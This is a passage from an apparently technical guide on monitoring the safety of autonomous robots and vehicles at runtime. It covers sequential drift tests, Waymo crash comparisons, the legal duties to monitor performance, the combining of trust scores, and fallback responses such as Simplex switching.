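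Simulated runs can make a monitor look better than it is, because a successful run usually stops early while a failed one continues until time runs out. A monitor that only counted seconds could then separate the two perfectly. *SAFE* avoids this by comparing the runs of each task over the same length of time. Römer and colleagues found a similar effect in monitors that add up a score from the beginning of the run. These monitors detected failures mainly because failed runs lasted longer, and by then it was too late to prevent much.

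## How is a gradual loss of performance detected?

An autonomous system can slowly get worse without any single run looking unusual. If a detector goes from missing 2% of pedestrians to missing 4%, the change appears only in a count of misses over many trips.

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett et al., 2025), a review of 136 papers, calls a gradual loss of performance "model performance decay". It often results from distribution shift in the inputs, which the review calls data drift. Another cause is concept drift, in which the inputs look the same but the correct answer changes. For example, if a city shortens the amber phase of its traffic lights, a robot that sees the same image of an amber light has less time to cross.

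### Why repeated checks cause false alarms

The obvious method is to keep a running average of the error rate and raise an alarm when it is significantly above the rate measured in tests, but repeated checks make a false alarm more likely. A significance test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm if engineers run it once, on a sample whose size they fixed in advance. A monitor repeats the test as new results arrive, and each check is another chance for random variation to trigger the alarm. The chance of at least one false alarm is about 14% with five equally spaced checks and about 25% with 20. If the monitor keeps checking indefinitely, it will eventually raise a false alarm.

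A running average also reacts slowly, because old results dilute new ones. After 10,000 results with an error rate of 2%, another 1,000 results at 4% raise the average only to 2.2%.

Sequential tests solve the first problem by setting a limit that takes all the checks into account, so the monitor can check after every result. Some of them also solve the second by discarding old good results.

### The cumulative sum test

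The cumulative sum test, or CUSUM, adds up small deviations until their total is too large to be chance. Suppose a fleet of delivery robots makes 1,000 trips a day and normally makes 16 requests for help, with a standard deviation of 4. Engineers want to detect a rise of one standard deviation, to 20 requests a day.

Each day, the monitor subtracts 16 and an allowance from the number of requests, then adds the result to a running sum. The allowance stops the sum from growing during normal operation. *Statistical Process Control* (Bourazas, 2026) gives the best allowance as half the rise the engineers want to detect. Here the allowance is 0.5 standard deviations, or 2 requests, so the monitor adds the day's requests minus 18. If the sum falls below zero, the monitor resets it to zero so that a long good period cannot hide a later decline.

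| Day | Help requests | Requests minus 18 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 21 | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 15 | −3 | 0 |
| 4 | 22 | 4 | 4 |
| 5 | 23 | 5 | 9 |
| 6 | 20 | 2 | 11 |
| 7 | 24 | 6 | 17 |
| 8 | 25 | 7 | 24 |

A limit of 4 standard deviations (16 requests) triggers an alarm on day 7, and a limit of 5 (20 requests) triggers it on day 8. A rule that judged each day separately and required a rise of 3 standard deviations, to 28 requests, would not have triggered an alarm.

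Engineers choose the limit by its average run length, which the statistical software maker SAS defines as the expected number of samples before the test signals. The average run length should be long when nothing has changed and short after a real change. For an allowance of 0.5 and a limit of 5, SigmaXL, another software maker, gives 465 samples with no change and 10.4 after a rise of one standard deviation. The other figures in the table come from the statistician David Siegmund's standard approximation, which matches both SigmaXL values to within 1%.

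| Change in the average | Limit of 4 | Limit of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (false alarms) | 169 samples | 465 samples |
| Half a standard deviation | 27 samples | 38 samples |
| One standard deviation | 8.3 samples | 10.4 samples |

With one sample a day, the lower limit detects the larger rise about two days sooner but causes nearly three times as many false alarms. These figures are for a test that checks for changes in both directions. A test that checks only for a rise in help requests will cause about half as many false alarms.

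A decline is more likely just after a software update, so engineers can then start the sum at half the limit instead of at zero. In SigmaXL's figures for a limit of 5, this cuts the average detection delay from 10.4 to 6.4 samples, while the average time between false alarms falls only from 465 to 430 samples.

These run lengths assume that the change is present from the start. They also assume that engineers know the normal average and standard deviation, which SigmaXL's *Average Run Length (ARL)* acknowledges is unlikely in practice. A small error in the average can make false alarms much more frequent. If engineers believe the normal number of requests is 15 when it is 16, a test that looks only for a rise, with a limit of 5, will raise a false alarm about every 140 days instead of every 930.

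A gradual decline also takes longer to detect than a sudden one. If the daily number of help requests rises by 0.2 each day, it stays within the allowance for the first ten days. Without random variation, the sum would pass a limit of 20 requests on about day 24, when the fleet would be making nearly 21 requests a day.

### Tests based on betting

Another family of sequential tests is based on an imaginary gambler who bets that performance has got worse. Suppose a detector was wrong on 2% of images during testing, and a person now checks its results one by one. The gambler starts with a capital of 1. Each error doubles the capital, and each correct result multiplies it by 0.96/0.98, a reduction of about 2%. If the error rate is still 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × (0.96/0.98) = 1, so the gambler gains nothing on average.

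The gambler's capital is called a test martingale. In a fair game, a gambler who starts with 1 has at most a 1% chance of ever reaching 100, because otherwise stopping there would give an average profit. An alarm set at 100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of ever going off falsely, however often the monitor checks. In general, as *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* (2024) explains, a limit of 1/*α* keeps the probability of a false alarm at or below *α*.

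If the error rate rises to 4%, the logarithm of the capital grows by 0.04 × ln 2 + 0.96 × ln(0.96/0.98) = 0.0079 per image on average. The capital then takes about ln 100 / 0.0079, or 580 images, to reach 100. At an error rate of 6%, it takes about 210 images.

The weakness of this test is that the gambler loses money while the detector works well. After 1,000 images at the normal error rate, the capital is typically about 0.002. If the error rate then rises to 4%, the alarm takes about 1,380 images instead of 580. Engineers can reset the capital to 1 whenever it falls below 1, which turns the test into a cumulative sum of logarithms. But the 1% guarantee no longer holds, because each reset gives the gambler a fresh start. The test then guarantees only that false alarms come at least 100 images apart on average. Raising the limit to 10,000 extends this to 10,000 images, but the alarm then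 takes up to about 1,160 images after a rise to 4%.

*Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2021) applies sequential testing to a model's error rate, or to another measure of harm chosen by the user. It raises a warning only when that measure has significantly increased, so a change in the weather that does not affect the error rate should not trigger one. The method controls false alarms under continuous checking without restricting how the data may change. However, it requires information about which results were wrong.

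### When correct answers arrive late or never

A robot can check some of its own outputs without human help. If it predicts where a bus will be in two seconds, it can measure the bus's position two seconds later and record the error. But if it fails to notice a pedestrian who then steps aside, nothing that happens later will reveal the mistake to it. A person has to look at the recording, which takes time and money.

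Having staff check images can delay the alarm more than the test does. If they review 50 randomly chosen images a day, collecting the 580 images in the example takes about 12 days. If they are also a week behind, the alarm comes after about 19 days.

The images must also be a random sample. A company that reviewed only those on which the network reported low confidence would find more errors per image, but it would miss a rise in confident errors. Relying on complaints and crashes would similarly miss any errors that nobody noticed.

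When correct answers never become available, engineers have to estimate performance indirectly. Naveed and colleagues report that monitors often do this using changes in the inputs or in the model's predictions. If a detector that normally reports 12 pedestrians per kilometre starts reporting 8, it may be missing people, or fewer people may be out walking because of rain. Concept drift is even harder to detect, because the inputs and predictions can stay the same while the correct answers change.

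*Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching* uses the entropy of a network's outputs as its proxy. Entropy measures how evenly the network spreads its confidence over the possible answers. A test martingale bets that the entropies no longer follow their usual distribution. In tests on ImageNet-C, a collection of photographs with artificial corruptions such as blur and noise, the martingale's capital reached as much as 10<sup>200</sup>, against an alarm limit of 100. At a steady growth rate, it would have passed the limit after about 1% of the images. The real delay was probably longer, because a betting scheme needs time to learn which way to bet. These corruptions also appear much more abruptly than dirt builds up on a lens.

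The method then adjusts the network until the entropies look normal again, which stops the capital from growing. But normal entropy doesn't prove the answers are correct, since a network can be confidently wrong. A proxy alarm is best treated as a reason to have people check more images.

### Safety performance indicators

A rise in the error rate matters most when it undermines a safety claim. Engineers can check for this using the safety performance indicators of UL 4600.

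For the delivery robots, the claim might be that a robot almost always finishes crossing a road at least one second before the next vehicle arrives. The indicator would be the share of crossings that leave less than a second, with a limit of one in 1,000. If a sequential test found that the share had risen above the limit, the robots would have to get a remote operator's approval for every crossing of that type, and engineers would have to revise the claim or fix the cause.

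The alarm at the kerb holds back one robot because of one bus. This indicator can show that the alarm itself is no longer working well, but it must not rely on the same measurements as the alarm. A robot that fails to detect a bus will log a wide margin, so the company should also check a sample of crossings against video or roadside sensors.

### How many miles a safety claim needs

The rarest and worst events are hard to track because there is so little data on them. After *n* miles with no events, the 95% upper bound on their rate is about 3/*n*, as in the calculation for Starship's 4,000 crossings.

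NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, estimates a national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles for 2025, down from 1.19 in 2024 (*Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025*, 2026). Early figures for 2026 are 0.99 for the first quarter, from NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities* (2026), and 1.12 for the first half, from the National Safety Council's *Traffic Fatalities Down Slightly in First Half of 2026* (2026), which uses a separate series.

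At the 2025 rate, a company's vehicles would have to drive 3 / (1.10 × 10<sup>−8</sup>), or about 272 million, miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is lower than the national average. A single death would raise this to about 430 million miles.

Those numbers hold only for an excellent safety record. If the vehicles were only 20% safer than average, some deaths would occur, and the company would need about 6 billion miles for a 50% chance of proving the improvement. The national rate is also a poor comparison for city taxis, because it includes motorways and rural roads.

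### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Waymo, which operates the largest driverless taxi service in the United States, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. That is nearly the 272 million in the calculation above, but Waymo says it still has too few miles to test for a difference in fatal crashes in the areas where it drives. It instead compares less severe outcomes in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area.

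Waymo compares its cars with all human drivers of passenger vehicles in the same counties, excluding motorways. It takes the human drivers' crashes from police records and gives more weight to the parts of each city where its own cars drive most. It counts its own crashes regardless of who was at fault.

The table shows the number of crashes expected of human drivers over the same distance and the number involving Waymo cars. Both were calculated from the differences and percentages Waymo published. The intervals are approximate and were calculated as if the human rate were known exactly.

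| Crash outcome | Expected of humans | Waymo | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |

The reduction varies widely by crash type. Waymo's cars were in 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, against 404 expected, a reduction of 96%. An earlier Waymo study of 56.7 million miles found the same reduction, with a 95% interval of 87% to 99%. In front-to-rear collisions, there were 88 crashes against 169 expected, a reduction of 48%.

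Waymo's adjustment for crashes not reported to the police is questionable. The company assumes that police records miss 32% of human drivers' injury crashes and raises the human crash rate accordingly. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%.

The serious-injury figure is less robust because it is based on three crashes. Waymo classifies these crashes from police reports and marks a case as "unknown" if it cannot get the report before publication. Two more serious-injury crashes would lower the reduction from 95% to 91%.

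Outside analysts have objected more broadly that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped, according to a Quartz (2026) article about an earlier release that covered more than 220 million miles. Comparing them with humans in the same areas makes the result fairer but doesn't show how the cars would perform on country roads. Waymo adds that none of these cities gets much snow and that it cannot adjust for the time of day, although crashes are more frequent late at night. The human group also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so the comparison does not establish that Waymo's cars are safer than a sober, attentive person.

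The results are strong evidence that the cars have had far fewer injury crashes than local drivers. They are much less useful for detecting a recent decline in performance, because Waymo combines all its miles and software versions. The cars drove about 50 million miles between April and June, and at the long-run rate they would have had about 34 injury crashes. If the rate had risen by half in those months, there would have been about 17 more. A sequential test on the quarterly count would probably detect that increase, but the overall reduction in injury crashes would fall only from 82.1% to 80.5%.

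Serious crashes are too rare even for a quarterly test. The long-run rate implies about one every six months, and if that rate tripled, nearly one in five quarters would still pass without any. Monitoring a fleet therefore requires leading indicators such as near misses. Published crash totals also arrive too late. For example, Waymo announced its results to the end of June on 24 September.

### Legal duties to monitor performance

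In the United States, operators of automated vehicles must report crashes to NHTSA under its Standing General Order, including every crash with an alleged injury or a deployed airbag. Waymo's comparison depends on these reports. Because the order covers crashes, it does not by itself provide data on error rates and near misses, which could reveal a decline earlier.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act goes further by requiring providers of high-risk AI systems to follow a written plan for collecting and analysing data on each system's performance throughout its lifetime. Providers must use the data to check that their systems still comply with the law. The article sets no error rate, sample size or maximum detection delay. In practice, the duty will take effect on the same dates as the Act's logging rules, starting in December 2027.

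The EU's separate approval rules for cars, published on EUR-Lex, require manufacturers to have a safety management system and to document that an automated driving system is free of unreasonable safety risks throughout its lifetime.

The draft UN regulation on automated driving would make monitoring a central part of approval. Manufacturers would have to continuously monitor and report their vehicles' performance on the road, and independent auditors would have to examine their safety management systems, according to UN News (2026). Japan's representative told a UN meeting in March that the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026). A parallel text, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation*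 (2026), also includes a framework for monitoring and reporting after deployment.

The regulation does not apply yet, because the United Nations period for objections runs until the end of January 2027. The guidance on interpreting the rules is still a draft, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that a vote is expected in March. One proposed addition, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would refer manufacturers to existing industry publications for help in choosing safety performance indicators.

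## Can trust be expressed as a single number?

A single score per robot would make it easier for a company to manage thousands of delivery robots. Its office team could check the lowest-scoring robots first, and a simple rule could stop any robot whose score fell below a limit. But engineers have to combine measures of very different things to get such a score, and some ways of combining them can hide a failure.

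Suppose a robot scores 0.99 for its camera, 0.99 for its positioning, 0.98 for its route planner and 0.20 for its brakes. The average is 0.79, which meets a minimum of 0.75 even though the robot can barely stop.

### Average, minimum or probability

The minimum of the four scores is 0.20, so a rule based on the minimum would stop the robot. If each score is the probability that a component works, and the robot needs all four, then the average is wrong. The probability that all four work can't be higher than 0.20, the score for the brakes. It is at least 0.16, because the four probabilities of failure add up to 0.84. If the failures are independent, the probability that all four work is the product of the scores, 0.19.

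The minimum and the product are close here because one component is much worse than the rest. With ten components at 0.97 each, the minimum is 0.97 but the product is only 0.74, because small risks accumulate. The minimum can also be too low. If the robot has a second brake that can stop it alone and works with probability 0.95, the probability that at least one brake works is 1 − 0.80 × 0.05 = 0.96. The product for the whole robot is then 0.92, but the minimum is still 0.20.

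A probabilistic model handles all these cases, but it needs real probabilities and some knowledge of how the failures are related. Many live measures are not probabilities. A crossing margin of 0.7 seconds, for example, must be converted to a scale from 0 to 1 before the model can use it, and the result depends on the conversion.

Some measures have no natural way to be converted into one another. *Collaborative Trustworthiness for Good Decision Making in Autonomous Systems* (Saidi, Schmickler and colleagues, 2025) ranks four cars near a pedestrian by how well placed each is to detect the person. A car ranks above another if it is at least as good in both distance and viewing angle, and better in one. Two of the cars are "incomparable" because one is closer and the other has the better angle.

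A single score has to rank one car above the other, and the order can depend on how the score weights each measure. Suppose car A is 10 metres away with a viewing angle of 40 degrees, car B is 20 metres away with an angle of 10 degrees, and smaller distances and angles are better. With one penalty point per metre and one per degree, A gets 50 points and B gets 30, so B ranks first. With five points per metre and still one per degree, A gets 90 and B gets 110, so A ranks first.

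### Trustworthiness levels

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* uses the minimum in a proposed scale of six levels for robots:

| Level | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| T0 | No claim of trustworthiness, only prototypes and demonstrations |
| T1 | Narrow, mostly predefined behaviour within physical limits and under constant supervision |
| T2 | Selected skills, with monitoring and timely human help |
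| T3 | A complete task in validated conditions, including recognising when to stop or ask for help |
| T4 | Several tasks, with foreseeable failures handled without immediate human help |
| T5 | A claim that remains justified through controlled changes in tasks, software and conditions |

The level depends on capability, safety, the engineering of the whole system, the strength of the evidence, and how the operator manages the robot in use. The least well supported safety-critical factor sets the highest level the robot can reach. A robot with a very capable AI model could therefore stay at T1 or T2 because its monitoring or fallback is poor, while a simple industrial machine could reach T4 within a tightly restricted area.

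Each level applies to a specific robot, task and set of conditions. The same delivery robot might qualify for T3 on quiet pavements by day and T1 at a busy junction at night. An operator would also have to downgrade it if monitoring became unavailable, an incident remained unresolved or the evidence expired.

Using the minimum makes sense for this purpose because good route planning cannot make up for a lack of evidence about braking. But the survey leaves the numerical thresholds to future standards for each industry, and until those exist, two assessors could easily give the same robot different levels.

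### How much evidence is behind the number

A success rate of 90% is much weaker evidence after ten trials than after a thousand. Subjective logic accounts for this by dividing an opinion about a claim into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. After *r* successes and *s* failures, belief is *r*/(*r* + *s* + 2), disbelief is *s*/(*r* + *s* + 2) and uncertainty is 2/(*r* + *s* + 2). The 2 is the usual choice for a claim that is either true or false, and a larger number would make uncertainty fall more slowly.

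An opinion also includes a base rate, which Jøsang's *Belief Calculus* describes as the belief held before any evidence. Engineers often set it to 0.5. The closest thing to a single score is the expected value, which is the belief plus the product of the base rate and the uncertainty.

| Successes | Failures | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
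| 500 | 500 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.002 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| 898 | 100 | 0.898 | 0.100 | 0.002 | 0.90 |

The expected value is the same for a robot that nobody has tested as for one that fails half the time. It is also nearly the same for eight trials without a failure as for 998 trials with 100 failures. Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, a curve showing how plausible each possible success rate is. After the eight successes, there is a 95% probability that the true rate is above 0.72. After the 998 trials, there is the same probability that it is above 0.88.

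When failures are rare, even a small uncertainty can be too large, because it has to be small compared with the failure rate that people are willing to accept. Starship's 4,000 successful crossings give an uncertainty of 0.0005, but a failure rate of 0.0005 would mean one failure in 2,000 crossings, far too many for a busy junction.

The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) warns that combining dependent evidence counts it twice. If a camera takes ten images a second and each image counts as a trial, a robot can collect 998 trials in under two minutes. The images might all show the same street in the same light, and the uncertainty of 0.002 would then be far too low.

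### Updating a safety argument during operation

Engineers can use such opinions to keep a safety argument up to date. The written argument, called an assurance case, divides the claim that a system is safe into smaller claims and gives evidence for each. According to *I came, I saw, I certified* (2024), a traditional assurance case is suitable only before deployment and can become wrong during operation, because people have to reassess it by hand. A dynamic assurance case connects its claims to runtime monitors. *Engineering Trustworthy Self-Adaptive Software with Dynamic Assurance Cases* (2017) describes ENTRUST, an early method for producing such cases for software that adapts itself while running.

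Herd and Heinemann use subjective logic to update their confidence in the claim that their traffic-cone detector works well enough. The detector's 2,440 test results give a belief of 0.956, a disbelief of 0.043 and an uncertainty of 0.0008. They then raise the uncertainty, because the test images may not be good enough to justify so much confidence.

While the car drives, the monitor processes ten video frames at a time. A frame counts as a failure if the detector misses at least half of the nearby cones. The simplest update would add these successes and failures to the earlier test results, but there are so many of those that two failures in ten frames would lower the expected value by less than 0.001.

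Herd and Heinemann therefore add an immediate penalty, which moves some of the belief to disbelief in proportion to the disbelief in the new opinion. In this example, the new disbelief is 2/12, or about 0.17. If that share of the belief moves, belief falls from about 0.96 to 0.80, then recovers slowly as good frames accumulate.

The quick reaction means the result no longer estimates how often the detector finds a cone. A detector that finds 96% of cones could have a belief of 0.80 just after a bad moment. This is acceptable for an alarm, but it would mislead a regulator who read the number as a detection rate.

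The researchers demonstrated the method in three simulated scenarios. Belief fell in the scenario with repeated failures and rose in the one without failures, and uncertainty shrank in both. The third, a short night drive, produced too little evidence to remove the uncertainty. The calculation behaved as intended, but the researchers did not test whether a fall in belief predicts later misses.

### A live probability for a taxiing aircraft

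In *Quantifying Assurance in Learning-enabled Systems*, Asaadi, Denney and Pai (2020) recommend changing the written argument only between missions, because it is mainly meant to convince people. During a mission, their method computes a probability for the machine to act on.

In their example, which resembles the one from He and colleagues, a neural network uses camera images to help keep an uncrewed taxiing aircraft near the runway's centre line. The claim is that the nose wheel stays within 2 metres of the line. A separate statistical model uses the images, the network's estimates and the aircraft's recent movement to compute the probability that the claim is true, now and for about the next 2 seconds. If the probability of being outside the limit reaches 30%, the claim no longer holds. The probability also determines whether the aircraft continues, slows down or stops.

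The researchers tested the model in a flight simulator, using combinations of weather and time of day that neither the network nor the model had been trained on. The table shows how often each correctly classified the aircraft as inside or outside the limit.

| Conditions | Network: inside | Network: outside | Model: inside | Model: outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear, 7:30 am | 85% | 95% | 100% | 100% |
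| Clear, 10:15 am | 83% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
| Overcast, 7:30 am | 87% | 85% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear, 11:45 am | 100% | 20% | 98% | 80% |
| Overcast, 12:15 pm | 100% | 1% | 80% | 99% |

The last two rows come from a differently trained network. Under an overcast midday sky, its estimates revealed only 1% of the cases where the aircraft was too far from the line. The statistical model detected 99% of them, but it also raised a false alarm in 20% of the cases where the aircraft was inside the limit.

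I think part of this improvement came from adding a second estimate of the aircraft's position. The model includes 280 decision trees trained to estimate position directly from the images, so the comparison doesn't show how much the probability calculation itself contributed. Both estimates also depend on the same camera, and the images used to build and test the model came from the same simulator. Asaadi and colleagues call themselves "cautiously optimistic" about the results.

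### Checking the assumptions behind a proof

*Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) observes that live updates to safety arguments are generally only weakly connected to the verification done at the design stage. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions* (2021), Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues connect the two directly. They start with a mathematical proof that a system is safe under certain assumptions. A separate monitor estimates the probability that each assumption holds, and a formula combines the estimates into confidence that the proof still applies.

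The same group's position paper, *Confidence Monitoring and Composition for Dynamic Assurance of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, gives the example of an underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. The assumptions that matter depend on the situation. When the vehicle reports no obstacle, the proof requires that it has not missed one. When it reports an obstacle, the proof requires that the obstacle is real and that the distance to it is roughly right.

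The formula printed in the paper swaps two of these assumptions. A monitor built from it would ignore the risk of a missed obstacle whenever the vehicle reported no obstacle, which is when that risk matters.

Confidence values can't always be multiplied, because failures can share a cause. For example, one blurry sonar image can lead to a missed obstacle, a false detection and a wrong distance. Suppose two assumptions each hold with probability 0.9. The probability that both hold is 0.81 if they fail independently, 0.9 if they always fail together and 0.8 if they never fail together.

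Ruchkin and colleagues compared several ways of combining two monitors in two simulated tests. One test used 2,002 runs of a car too weak to drive straight up a hill, so it first had to climb the opposite slope to gain speed. A run counted as safe if the car reached the top of the hill within 110 steps. The other test used 194 runs of an underwater vehicle that had to stay between 10 and 50 metres from a pipeline, sometimes with a stuck fin.

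The table shows two measures for each method. The first, ranking, is the AUC, also used in the *SAFE* tests, and here it measures how well the method tells safe cases from unsafe ones. For the second, the researchers sorted the cases into ten groups by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its cases that turned out safe. The table gives the largest overstatement in percentage points, and a negative value means the method was too cautious in every group.

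| Method | Car: ranking | Vehicle: ranking | Car: overstatement | Vehicle: overstatement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First monitor alone | 70% | 80% | 46 | 32 |
| Second monitor alone | 67% | 66% | 44 | 32 |
| Weighted average | 74% | 81% | 47 | 42 |
| Product | 78% | 82% | 18 | 18 |
| Product squared | 78% | 82% | 18 | −4 |
| Logistic regression | 76% | 83% | −2 | 14 |
| Bayesian estimate | 76% | 92% | 57 | 22 |

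The weighted average ranked cases better than either monitor alone, but its confidence was sometimes more than 40 percentage points too high. This fits the theory, since Ruchkin and colleagues could prove a limit on overconfidence for the product of the two monitors' confidences but not for the weighted average. A product of 0.75 means that both monitors are at least 75% confident, while an equally weighted average of 0.75 could come from one at 100% and the other at 50%.

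Logistic regression and the Bayesian estimate use past runs to learn how to combine the monitors. The Bayesian estimate was by far the best at ranking the underwater runs, but it was the most overconfident method for the car. An operator could use such a score to decide which vehicle to check first, but could not rely on it as a probability.

The researchers also tried to make the monitors more cautious by penalising overconfidence more heavily during calibration. The product then stopped overstating safety for the underwater vehicle, but its largest overstatement for the car stayed at 18 points because one monitor became less cautious when it was already more than 90% confident. The researchers suggest using this kind of monitoring as an early warning rather than as the final judgement of safety.

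A system with a low score can still be safe, because a false assumption behind the proof does not always lead to danger. In the tests, the car was safe in 18% of the cases where an assumption was false, and the underwater vehicle in 6%. If this happened often, the monitor would raise many false alarms.

### How far the supervisor trusts the system

Even with a sound score, an accident can still happen if the robot's supervisor ignores the score or relies on it too much. Máté and colleagues describe trust calibration as matching a person's trust to what the system can do. For a supervisor, this means relying on the robot when it is reliable and checking or overruling it when it isn't.

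Questionnaires are the simplest way to measure trust, but filling one in interrupts the work, and people may act differently from how they answer. Reliance behaviour is easier to collect during operation. For example, a company can log how often a remote operator approves a robot's proposed crossing without watching the video.

Researchers can also estimate trust using signals from the operator's body. A camera can track how often the operator looks at the video feed, electrodes on the fingers can measure changes in skin conductance caused by sweating, and electrodes on the scalp can record brain activity. These signals are all indirect measures of trust. A rise in skin conductance could mean that the operator distrusts the robot or that a colleague has just shouted.

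Such estimates may not transfer well from one person to another. Máté and colleagues cite a model that divides trust into a person's general tendency to trust, the effect of the situation, and what the person has learned from experience. Two operators can therefore trust the same robot to different degrees, and their skin conductance can differ even at rest. A fair test of an estimator has to use people whose data was not used to train it. Otherwise, the estimator may only have learned the individual habits of the operators in the training data.

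A single number can also hide poor calibration. Suppose a robot proposes 100 crossings, 80 in daylight and 20 in the dark, and is correct on 95% of the daylight crossings and 70% of the dark ones, or 90 of the 100. An operator who approves 90% of the proposals in both conditions relies on the robot too much in the dark and slightly too little in daylight, but seems perfectly calibrated overall because reliance and reliability are both 90%.

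Matching the two percentages in each condition would not be enough either. If the operator approved 70% of the dark crossings at random, 14 would go ahead and about 4 of those would be unsafe. A better measure counts, for each condition, the unsafe proposals the operator approves and the safe ones the operator refuses.

Showing operators the system's confidence could help if that confidence is low for the right crossings. Asaadi and colleagues built a display of the taxiing probability for safety observers and refined it with feedback from their industrial partners. But the published tests compare the probability with the aircraft's position in the simulator, so they don't show whether the display improved the observers' decisions. A display based on the weighted average in Ruchkin and colleagues' tests could have made operators' decisions worse, since that average sometimes overstated safety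 by more than 40 points.

Explanations carry a similar risk. According to work cited by Máté and colleagues, they make a system more predictable, and so raise users' trust, without making it more dependable. To test any such display, researchers would have to count operators' correct and incorrect decisions, because asking operators whether they trust the robot more would not show whether the added trust is justified.

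### One score or several limits

I think a small set of separate limits is better than a single score for deciding when to stop a robot. If the brakes have their own limit, good camera performance cannot hide their failure. The operator can also see which limit was crossed, which a combined score of 0.19 would not show. This matters because failing brakes and a dirty lens call for different responses.

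Checking each component against a separate limit can still miss the combined effect of several small problems. If five components each work with probability 0.95 and each has a lower limit of 0.90, all five pass. But if their failures are independent, the probability that all five work is only 0.77. A combined probability would reveal this if the individual figures are well calibrated.

The two approaches can work together if the combined probability can only add caution. Breaking any limit would trigger that limit's own response, however high the combined probability. A low combined probability would slow the robot or alert an operator even when every limit was satisfied. The operator's screen could sort the robots by combined probability and show next to each one the measure closest to its limit.

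## What should happen after an alarm?

The best response to an alarm depends on what has gone wrong and how likely the alarm is to be false. The table lists the main options from mildest to most drastic, using the delivery robot as the example.

| Response | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Log the event | Record a brief fall in the detector's confidence | Prevents nothing on this trip |
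| Warn a person | Show an operator live video of the crossing | The operator may need too long to understand the scene |
| Slow down | Halve the speed on a wet pavement | The robot spends longer in any dangerous place |
| Restrict actions | Cross only at junctions with signals | There may be no permitted route left |
| Correct a command | Soften a turn that would tip the robot over | Repeated corrections can hide a failing planner |
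| Switch to a fallback | Let a simple program drive back to the kerb | The fallback needs room and working sensors |
| Stop | Brake and stay still | The stopping place may be dangerous |

The deadline rules out some of these responses. An operator who needs ten seconds to understand a scene can't help with a bus that arrives in six. When there is more time, engineers can have the system begin with a response that does little harm if the alarm is false. Automated lane keeping, for example, prompts the driver before it starts any minimum-risk manoeuvre.

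Even a mild response, such as slowing down, can be dangerous in some places. Halving the robot's speed from 1.5 metres a second cuts its braking distance from 0.75 metres to 0.19, which helps on a crowded pavement. But in the middle of a road, slowing down this much doubles the time the robot needs to get out of the way of a bus.

### Why stopping can be dangerous

*Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* argues that robots have no universally safe response to an alarm, because stopping at once can be hazardous when a robot is balancing, carrying a load or touching someone. Many industrial machines have a red button that cuts the power, which is usually the right response for a machine that is bolted down. But a two-legged robot stays upright only because its motors keep correcting its posture. If a monitor cuts their power, the robot falls, possibly onto someone nearby.

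An aeroplane cannot stop in the air, because its wings need forward speed to produce lift. A drone with rotors can hover, but only until its battery runs out. If it cuts its motors at a height of 30 metres, it hits the ground at up to 24 metres a second.

A car can stop almost anywhere, but other drivers may not expect it to. Suppose an automated car stops in a motorway lane just beyond a bend, and the next driver comes round at 130 km/h with 120 metres of clear view. With a reaction time of 1.5 seconds, that driver covers 54 metres before braking. If the second car then slows at 5 metres per second squared, it hits the stationary one at about 90 km/h. Driving slowly to the hard shoulder might be safer if the automated car can still steer and detect what is around it.

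### Simplex and the last moment to switch

The classic design for switching to a fallback is Simplex, which dates from the 1990s. An advanced controller normally runs the machine, while a trusted fallback, simple enough for engineers to verify thoroughly, stands by. A monitor switches control of the motors between them. The advanced controller can then make serious mistakes without causing an accident, as long as the monitor switches while the fallback can still recover.

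Suppose a drone is flying at 6 metres a second towards the boundary of its permitted area. The monitor checks its position every 0.5 seconds, so the drone travels 3 metres between checks. Its fallback is to brake to a hover, which takes 6 metres.

At 12 metres from the boundary, the drone may continue. It will travel 3 metres before the next check and needs 6 to stop, which leaves 3 to spare. At 9 metres there is nothing to spare, so the monitor must switch now, and the drone stops 3 metres inside the boundary. A limit equal to the stopping distance of 6 metres would be too low, because the drone could pass one check at 6.5 metres and be only 3.5 metres from the boundary at the next.

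This example assumes that the measured position is exact, the air is still, braking starts instantly and the drone keeps a constant speed until then. Suppose instead that the measured position can be wrong by 1 metre, the switch takes 0.2 seconds to have an effect (during which the drone travels 1.2 metres), and a tailwind lengthens the braking distance to 7.2 metres. The total is 3 + 1 + 1.2 + 7.2 = 12.4 metres, so the drone must already switch at 12.

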